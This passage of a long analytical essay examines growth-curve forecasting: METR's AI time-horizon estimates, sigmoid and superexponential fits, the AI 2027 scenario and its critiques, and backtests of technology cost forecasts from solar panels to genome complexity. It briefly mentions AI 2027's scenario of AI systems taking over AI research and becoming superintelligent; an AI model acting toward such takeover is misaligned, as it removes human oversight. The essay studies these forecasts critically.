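The first row hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the curve steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change came from the task set itself.

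Others had noticed faster growth before the revision. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record.

The next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and used still longer tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a doubling time of seven months. Because the task set changed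 again, the difference between 89 and 110 days doesn't show that growth has slowed since January.

### What happens when a model solves almost every task

METR can locate a 50% horizon accurately only if it has enough tasks that a model often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. By the time of the report, the best models were solving most of them.

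The formula shows why this widens the intervals. Suppose β is 0.8 and a model's horizon is either 12 or 66 hours. On a one-hour task, the model would succeed 88% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second, so such tasks hardly separate the two. On a 30-hour task, the rates would be 32% and 66%. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of them.

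METR's first measurement of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, had a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis on 3 March. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. The first interval spans four doublings, which is almost a year and a half of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it had been using.

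Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate when METR had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and 2.3 times when it had 31.

The slope of the series is more reliable than its level, because an error shared by all models moves every horizon by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the series, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

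The shape of the curve depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025. Steady exponential growth in human time would mean slow progress on Fithian's difficulty scale during those years and faster progress afterwards.

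### The sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

METR explains on its website that it doesn't fit a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but they don't show that no ceiling exists.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which they call a sigmoid, to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date. If the curve was right, growth had already begun to level off.

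Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which keeps proportional errors small. A single miss of about 71 minutes on a model with a three-hour horizon would account for METR's entire squared error across the 15 models.

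The sigmoid fits poorly on a logarithmic scale. A logistic curve with this midpoint that also fits the 2025 models gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, while METR's estimate at the time was 5.4 minutes. The curve is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but this adds only about 26 to the total squared error when horizons are measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable because they minimise different errors.

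They also write that they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version, *Position*, repeats that aim, although its full title states flatly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

A second model in the same paper gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for the "reasoning" that developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The midpoint is in November 2024 for the basic model and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning, exactly a year after the single sigmoid's midpoint. Growth continues while at least one component is still rising, so new breakthroughs could prolong it indefinitely. In the simplified case that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, all components rise equally steeply,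 and the growth rate falls each time one levels off. The growth rate in METR's series has risen since 2023, so later components would have to be steeper than earlier ones to match it.

### How later models compare with the fitted ceiling

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is 6 June 2025. For the models on either side of that date, METR originally estimated 94 minutes (o3, released in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, released in July). The ceiling was therefore about 200 minutes.

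Before the paper came out, METR had published an estimate above the sigmoid's ceiling, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes on 19 December 2025. The 15 models in the fit end just before Opus 4.5. That estimate didn't rule out the sigmoid, because its interval began at 110 minutes, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ruled it out eleven days after the paper's date. Even if we raise the ceiling by 55%, as much as the revised tasks raised GPT-5's horizon, it comes to 5.2 hours, and the corrected interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. A 40-hour working week is twelve times the original ceiling.

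In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks this fit first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts that kept expecting growth in solar power and the fall in birth rates to level off. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that people expect this to happen at the moment they do their analysis. He argues that anyone who predicts a ceiling should either model what produces the growth or explain why they reject Lindy's Law as a default. Under Lindy's Law, a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

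Alexander dates the trend from 2019, which gives it a median of seven more years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The 22% comes from a distribution in which a trend that has lasted s years continues for at least u more with probability s / (s + u), here 7/9. But his rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which METR's figures suggest was about 2024, roughly two years before he wrote. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is 50%. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will then slow down or speed up.

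### AI 2027 and its superexponential curve

Alexander also wrote the story in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. One of its supporting models forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that does all of a leading company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The model extended METR's 80% horizon until it reached a chosen threshold. One forecaster set the threshold at tasks of a month and a half, and another at tasks of ten years.

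In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the models' code. AI 2027's forecasters had split most of their probability about equally between an exponential and a superexponential curve. On the superexponential curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

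With T₀ for the first doubling time and α for the reduction, n doublings take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n and putting it into H = H₀ × 2ⁿ gives

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(−k), where k = −log(2) / log(1 − α)

For α = 0.1, k is 6.58, and H becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α, or 45 months. This curve belongs to the same family as the 1960 population formula, in which k was 0.99.

The date when the curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, and the threshold has little effect on when the coder arrives. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the curve reaches a horizon of a month and a half after 29 months, and a horizon of ten years after 37 months. An exponential with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would take 45 and 73 months to reach the same horizons. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the Project's simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds,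 the most probable arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The original model fixed α at 10% in every run. Titotal found no justification for that value and pointed out that "superexponential" covers infinitely many curves. He fitted two of them, with three parameters each, to METR's data. They matched it almost equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. He also did not think the recent speed-up supported the original model's formula, since it could be a temporary boost or a move to a faster exponential.

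The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data. The Project never asked anyone to trust its model completely. It compares the exercise to war games, which help people prepare for a war without predicting its course, and argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

The Project's 45% weight on superexponential growth came largely from arguments outside METR's record. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if developers can build one with a finite amount of computing, the curve must steepen at some point. The Project also expects skills learned on one long task to carry over to others. It now thinks 45% was too low.

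The first argument depends on measuring tasks by human time, as METR does. It supports the claim that progress will accelerate at some point, but doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Smaller changes also affected the forecast. After the Project fixed the errors that titotal and another critic had found, and made a few improvements of its own, one forecaster's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

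### The forecast of November 2026

The Project's forecasts have since become much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

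The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. That speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

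Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' earlier model gave a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They therefore ruled out curves by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. The remaining histories had a median arrival date of February 2027. Requiring them to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 as well moved the date later, because the histories that met both conditions accelerated less sharply than those that only had to match November. Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

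The histories that survived the filter came from parameter values that the model's makers had thought improbable. Those values may be right, or the model's structure may be wrong and the filter may have kept the versions that fit the evidence least badly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no strong conclusion.

The filter also relied on an uncertain number. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

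The data that METR could publish also fit more than one curve. The forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the points quite well. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment, but a jump plus a smaller acceleration would imply slower future growth than a doubling of the rate.

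### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to performance on real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models perform tasks inside the companies. Naam compares the horizons from this internal data with those he infers from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

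He attributes the gap to how researchers build benchmarks. A task that a computer can score needs a clear goal and a checkable answer, which much real work lacks. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, without changing the shape of the curve. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark curves predict. If that continues, real work follows a flatter curve than METR's tasks do, and no single correction factor will convert one curve into the other.

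However, four months is a short record, and Naam compares measured internal results with inferred benchmark horizons. He also responds to the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of a company's requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it would never reach 80%, however short the tasks. Internal horizons at 50% success would be less sensitive.

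Naam's data and METR's assessment cover different companies. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but he can't check this because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures.

### Which curves survive

Results on METR's own tasks now rule out a logistic curve with a ceiling of about 200 minutes. They are also strong evidence against a single exponential that doubles every seven months. Starting from the revised estimate of about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 17 hours a year later, while a 131-day doubling time gives 37 hours. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. Intervals for such long horizons are so wide that 17 hours might still be possible, but the interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes seven months.

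The original superexponential line from *AI 2027* rose too fast, at least in its first year. A reply in tdo's thread pointed out that the line put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon would have been only about 80 minutes by December.

Wide intervals have done better than single curves. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The November estimate is close to her 80th percentile.

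At least three kinds of curve remain. In the table, each starts at 40 hours in November 2026. The logistic has a ceiling of 400 hours and had an early doubling time of 3.6 months. On the superexponential, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Curve | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 210 hours | 370 hours | 400 hours |
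| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | 41,000 hours |
| Superexponential | 470 hours | 9,600 hours | 470,000 hours |

All three curves, traced backwards, stay within a factor of about two of METR's revised estimates for models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Opus 4.5. The 400-hour ceiling would have slowed growth by only 10% so far, less than the uncertainty in the doubling time. The highest forecast is 2.2 times the lowest after one more year and more than a thousand times the lowest after three years, when horizons range from ten working weeks to over 200 working years.

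Older models help distinguish between the curves. For the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, the superexponential gives a time horizon of 3.7 minutes, close to METR's revised estimate of 3.5. The exponential and the logistic both give about half a minute, which is too low by a factor of about seven. A forecaster can keep either of these two curves only by assuming that growth changed pace in about 2024. One possible cause of such a change is that developers began to train models explicitly for reasoning that year.

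## Testing forecast intervals on past technologies

Researchers have dozens of records of how technologies became cheaper, so they can test a forecasting method on past cases before using it on a new one. These tests are the strongest argument for fitting one simple curve, as long as the interval around the curve allows for the right kinds of error.

### How a backtest checks an interval

To backtest a method, a forecaster hides every observation after some past year, fits the method to the rest, and writes down an interval for a later year. The forecaster then checks whether the actual value fell inside the interval, moves the cut-off forward by a year, and repeats. A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals contain about 90% of the outcomes, and its 50% intervals contain about half. *Prequential posteriors* (2025) defines a single calibration error that covers all levels. For each of 100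 stated probabilities, the researcher measures the gap between that probability and the share of outcomes inside the matching interval. The calibration error is the median gap, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated method.

Forecast intervals can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives an absurdly wide interval nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time will be right 90% of the time, so a test has to reward narrow intervals as well as calibration. Errors can also cancel out when results are pooled across technologies, for example if the intervals are too narrow for volatile technologies and too wide for steady ones.

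A small test provides little evidence of whether a method's intervals are well calibrated. If a forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, 16 or fewer of those intervals will contain the outcome about 13% of the time. A success rate of 80% in a test of this size is therefore weak evidence against the method.

Large tests often contain less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts overlap. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made most of their test forecasts from six yearly prices each. Their 38 yearly transistor prices give 528 combinations of starting year and target year. But a ten-year forecast uses 15 yearly price changes, five to fit the trend and ten to test it. The transistor record allows 23 such forecasts, and no more than two can be chosen without sharing data.

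To allow for the overlap between forecasts, Farmer and Lafond generated thousands of artificial data sets with records as long as the real ones, made the same forecasts on them, and checked whether the real errors were within the simulated range. They simulated each technology independently, although 39 of the 53 were chemicals or metals, whose costs can rise or fall together. Many of the chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end just before the oil price shock of 1973.

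### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for the cost of a technology on 62 records of 10 to 39 years, for products from beer to transistors. The two best-known formulas were generalised versions of Moore's law and Wright's law:

- Moore's law: y = B × e^(−at). The cost y falls by the same percentage every year.
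- Wright's law: y = B × x^(−w). The cost falls by the same percentage each time x, the total number of units ever produced, doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 from a study of aircraft.

The other four were Wright's law with a one-year lag and formulas based on annual production alone, on annual and cumulative production together, and on cumulative production and time together. The last fitted past data well, but it was flexible enough to fit the noise too, and it forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

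To measure a forecast's error, they took the base-10 logarithm of the actual cost divided by the forecast cost, ignored its sign, and took the square root. They chose the square root because it grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead:

√|log₁₀(actual / forecast)| ≈ α + β × (years ahead)

For the five remaining formulas, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β was between 0.024 and 0.028. With typical values of α = 0.17 and β = 0.025, a forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after 10 years and 2.8 after 20.

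Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors differed only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies, so the type of product, such as beer or computer memory, was a better guide to the likely error than the choice of formula.

The economist Devendra Sahal had explained why the two laws are hard to separate. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = A × e^(gt), then e^(−at) is proportional to x^(−a/g), and Moore's law becomes Wright's law with w = a/g. Nagy and colleagues measured a, g and w separately and found that w was close to a/g for most of the technologies. We therefore can't tell from the records whether costs fall because time passes or because factories gain experience. This hardly matters for a forecast that assumes production will keep growing at the same rate.

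### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond fitted only Moore's law, but with a more careful account of its errors. Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's departure from the line as a separate error. In Farmer and Lafond's model, as in Roodman's, a shock changes the quantity itself:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest cost and adds τ × μ, with μ estimated as the average of the last m yearly changes. The variance of the forecast error is

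K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variance of the forecast error is the sum of two terms. The first, τ × K², comes from future shocks, because each of the τ years ahead adds a shock with variance K². The second, τ² × K²/m, comes from error in the estimated trend. An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and extending the trend for τ years multiplies its error by τ and its variance by τ². The second term is larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the record does. With m = 5 and τ = 20, the terms are 20K² and 80K², so most of the uncertainty comes from error in the estimated trend.

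The forecaster also has to estimate K. This multiplies the average squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 but only 1.07 for m = 33. It also replaces the normal distribution with Student's t, which gives more probability to extreme values.

Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the size the formula predicted, which let them pool results from technologies as different as milk and DNA sequencing. Across 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. If errors follow a bell curve with twice the assumed variance, a 90% interval contains the outcome only about 76% of the time.

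The revised model corrects this by adding a fraction θ of each year's shock again the next year, so a shortage of materials can raise costs two years running. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons, and the pooled errors followed the predicted distribution to within the variation expected by chance.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the same errors, so the match in overall size isn't an independent test. Choosing one parameter couldn't also ensure that the errors grew as predicted over 20 horizons and had the predicted distribution, so those results are more convincing. The θ estimated from the individual records was only about 0.25, so the larger value may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changing trends.

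### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, and the median forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

Future shocks contribute 17 to the variance formula, and the uncertain trend contributes 17²/33, or 8.8. Without carry-over, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76. With θ = 0.63, the full formula gives 1.03. The table shows how much each source of error widens the forecast.

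| Errors included | Standard deviation of log price | 90% interval for 2030, per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | 0.62 | $0.05 to $0.41 |
| Future shocks and uncertain trend | 0.76 | $0.04 to $0.52 |
| Both, with shocks that carry over | 1.03 | $0.03 to $0.82 |

The upper end of the last interval equals the 2013 price, so the model gives a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper after 17 years. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have thought that outcome impossible.

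The same calculation can compare two technologies. If a rival cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and its price had no trend, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper in about 2024.

### The same method for experience curves

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the method to Wright's law, which is also called the experience curve. They replaced the constant yearly trend with ω × X, where X is the year's growth in the logarithm of cumulative production. The error variance becomes

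σ² × (τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. If production always grows at the same rate r, the fraction is (τr)²/(mr²), or τ²/m, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. Large swings in production growth would make ω easier to estimate. But cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths out the swings.

Wright's law forecast the costs of 51 technologies only slightly better than Moore's law did, even though Lafond and colleagues used actual future production in the Wright's law forecasts. For solar panels, Wright's law predicted a yearly change of −0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, and Moore's law predicted −0.1213.

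Wright's law and Moore's law give different predictions for the effect of a subsidy. In the solar data, cost falls 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. If production causes the fall, as Wright's law assumes, a subsidy that leads to one extra doubling makes panels 23% cheaper. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so the subsidy changes nothing. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and cost is well established but its cause is not.

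### When one simple curve is enough

These results answer part of the objection to fitting one curve. The interval around the town's exponential was too narrow because it allowed only for errors in the counts and the parameters. A random walk with drift also has one formula, but its shocks produce many different paths, including some that level off for a decade and some that speed up. The forecaster doesn't need to list those paths, and can use other technologies to check that the interval allows for enough of them.

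The test depends on what Nagy and colleagues call their key postulate, that all technologies follow the same kind of process and differ only in their parameters. Forecasters estimate each technology's trend from its own past and use the rest of the set to judge how far to trust such trends. Nobody can verify that a new technology belongs to the set. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their records come from published experience curves and probably overrepresent successes.

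Farmer and Lafond made a similar selection openly. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not become significantly cheaper over their whole records, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster working partway through a record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The tests therefore measure how well the intervals work for technologies that kept improving, and may understate the chance that improvement stops.

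The intervals also assume that the process stays the same. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they used longer histories, which is what we would expect from a stable process. This held for histories of up to 35 yearly changes, though only five records were long enough to provide the longest histories. Their data include some trend changes, so the intervals allow for changes of the usual size and frequency. More than about 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall somewhat less than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

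### Expert forecasts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared four versions of these models with forecasts previously collected from experts. They made model forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies, then compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts were made. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost. The models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies.

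The experts generally gave narrower ranges. They can be wrong in either direction. Farmer and Lafond note that experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. For solar power, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost in ten years.

The models did better than the experts, but the median forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests. Even if the tests were independent and each median had an even chance of being too high, at least five of the six would be too high 11% of the time.

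Experts may be more useful for questions other than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use the ratings to choose a range of learning rates from similar technologies. For three energy technologies, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

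### Why official forecasts underestimated solar power

Energy agencies and modellers have repeatedly underestimated how much solar power would be deployed and overestimated its price. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios, which found that most had overestimated the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries. Even short-term forecasts by the research company BloombergNEF, issued in the first quarter of each year, have averaged about 10% below actual deployment since 2011, according to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries*.

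The choice of candidate curves partly explains this. Many energy models set a maximum growth rate for renewable power, or a "floor cost" below which prices could not fall. There was little evidence for these limits, which excluded curves on which progress continued at its past rate, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The 1960 population forecast had done the opposite, excluding every curve that slows down.

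Extending the trend in solar deployment without any limit also produced a forecast that was much too high. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that simple extrapolation put solar energy at 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while a scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar's share of all energy is still well below a tenth. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. They gave this extrapolation no interval, and the error formula they had tested applied only to costs.

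### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have backtested forecasts of deployment as well as cost. In *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025) studied eight technologies, including solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, in 39 countries. They combined six S-shaped curves, three assumptions about growth rates and four lengths of history into 72 models, and weighted each model by how well it would have forecast 2012 to 2022.

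No single model was best in every case, and models that used the logistic curve did worst on average. In a test on 2017 to 2022, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single model and had more reliable intervals. This supports keeping several curves when a quantity must level off but the record doesn't show where. Actual values were usually inside the middle 50% of the forecast distribution, which suggests the intervals may have been somewhat too wide. Yet values for solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, the technologies that grew fastest, tended to exceed the median forecasts.

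In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) present a tested method for forecasting any technology that follows an S-curve. Their 90% interval for 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar power and 4 to 17 for wind (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours). The median for solar is about 85, roughly equal to all the useful energy that people consume today. They conclude that even the most aggressive official scenarios are too pessimistic about solar.

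The upper end of the solar interval is 16 times the lower end, even though the method uses only one family of curves. The upper end is also more than three times today's useful energy consumption, so a forecast of total energy demand might rule out some of the highest curves. The method applies only if solar power follows an S-curve, and Tankwa (2026) argues in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that S-curves are regularities in past data, not universal laws.

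For newer technologies, the choice of model can matter more than the rate of learning. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A forecaster has to decide whether experience with one design or in one country also lowers costs for other designs or in other countries. Different reasonable assumptions led to substantially different cost forecasts from the same learning rate, and electrolysers have too short a history for a backtest to show which assumption is most accurate.

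### Events with no comparable records

When a trend is unique, forecasters have no similar cases from which to estimate how often such trends break. World population and AI time horizons, for example, are each a single record. A forecaster can still backtest within one record, as Roodman did for 14 dates in the history of the world economy, and such tests can expose a bad model. But if the question is whether growth will do something for the first time, every test date comes before the event, so a model can pass every test and still be wrong about it.

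Forecasters can use the history of another technology as a comparison, but the forecast then depends largely on which technology they choose. In the late 1950s, nuclear power would have seemed a natural comparison for solar panels, because both were new sources of electricity with almost no cost history. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had risen two- or threefold.

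## Reading growth curves from evolution

Life on Earth, like world population, has only one history, so nobody can backtest a forecasting method on other examples. Even so, researchers have fitted growth curves to this history and extended them billions of years into the past or decades into the future.

### An exponential that starts before the Earth

Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, argue that life is about 9.7 billion years old, more than twice the age of the Earth. Their estimate extends a line that Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, fitted to the complexity of five groups of organisms. He measured complexity by the number of base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, in functional DNA, leaving out repeated sequences.

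| Group | Appeared (billion years ago) | Functional genome (base pairs) | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells) | 3.5 | 500,000 | 340,000 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 2.05 | 2.9 million | 6.5 million |
| Worms | 1.0 | 73 million | 56 million |
| Fish | 0.5 | 130 million | 160 million |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 million | 340 million |

With G for the functional genome and a for the age in billions of years, the line is

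log₁₀(G) = 8.64 − 0.89 × a

The genome grows 7.8-fold every billion years, and the line accounts for 97% of the variation in log₁₀(G) (R² = 0.97). G equals one base pair when a is 8.64 / 0.89, or 9.7. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth through space. (They give a doubling time of 376 million years, but the line implies 338 million.)

To estimate the uncertainty, Sharov moved the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and a factor of two in size, which put the origin between 7 and 13 billion years ago. That range allows for errors in the points, but not for a different growth rate before 3.5 billion years ago, where there are no points. The extrapolation covers 6.2 billion years, almost twice as long as the record.

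In a review printed with the paper, Chris Adami called it "an example of how not to analyze data" and compared it to predicting a world record from his own four marathon times. He also objected that life can't have begun with a few base pairs, so the estimated date of its origin depends on the size of the first genome. The line reaches 4.5 billion years ago, when the Earth formed, at about 43,000 base pairs. Sharov replied that a gradual start from single coding elements is more likely than the sudden assembly of a large genome.

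Another reviewer, Eugene Koonin, pointed out that only one of the five points represents prokaryotes, although they were the only life for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years. There is no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time. He thought complexity had probably risen very fast at first and then stopped. Sharov answered that if prokaryote genomes have always grown more slowly, life must be even older. That follows only if growth before the first known cells was no faster than growth afterwards, which is the assumption in dispute. An origin on Earth would require the genome to grow by a factor of about 100,000 in a few hundred million years, then by a factor of only 1,000 in the next 3.5 billion. That curve is irregular, but it fits all five points as well as the straight line does.

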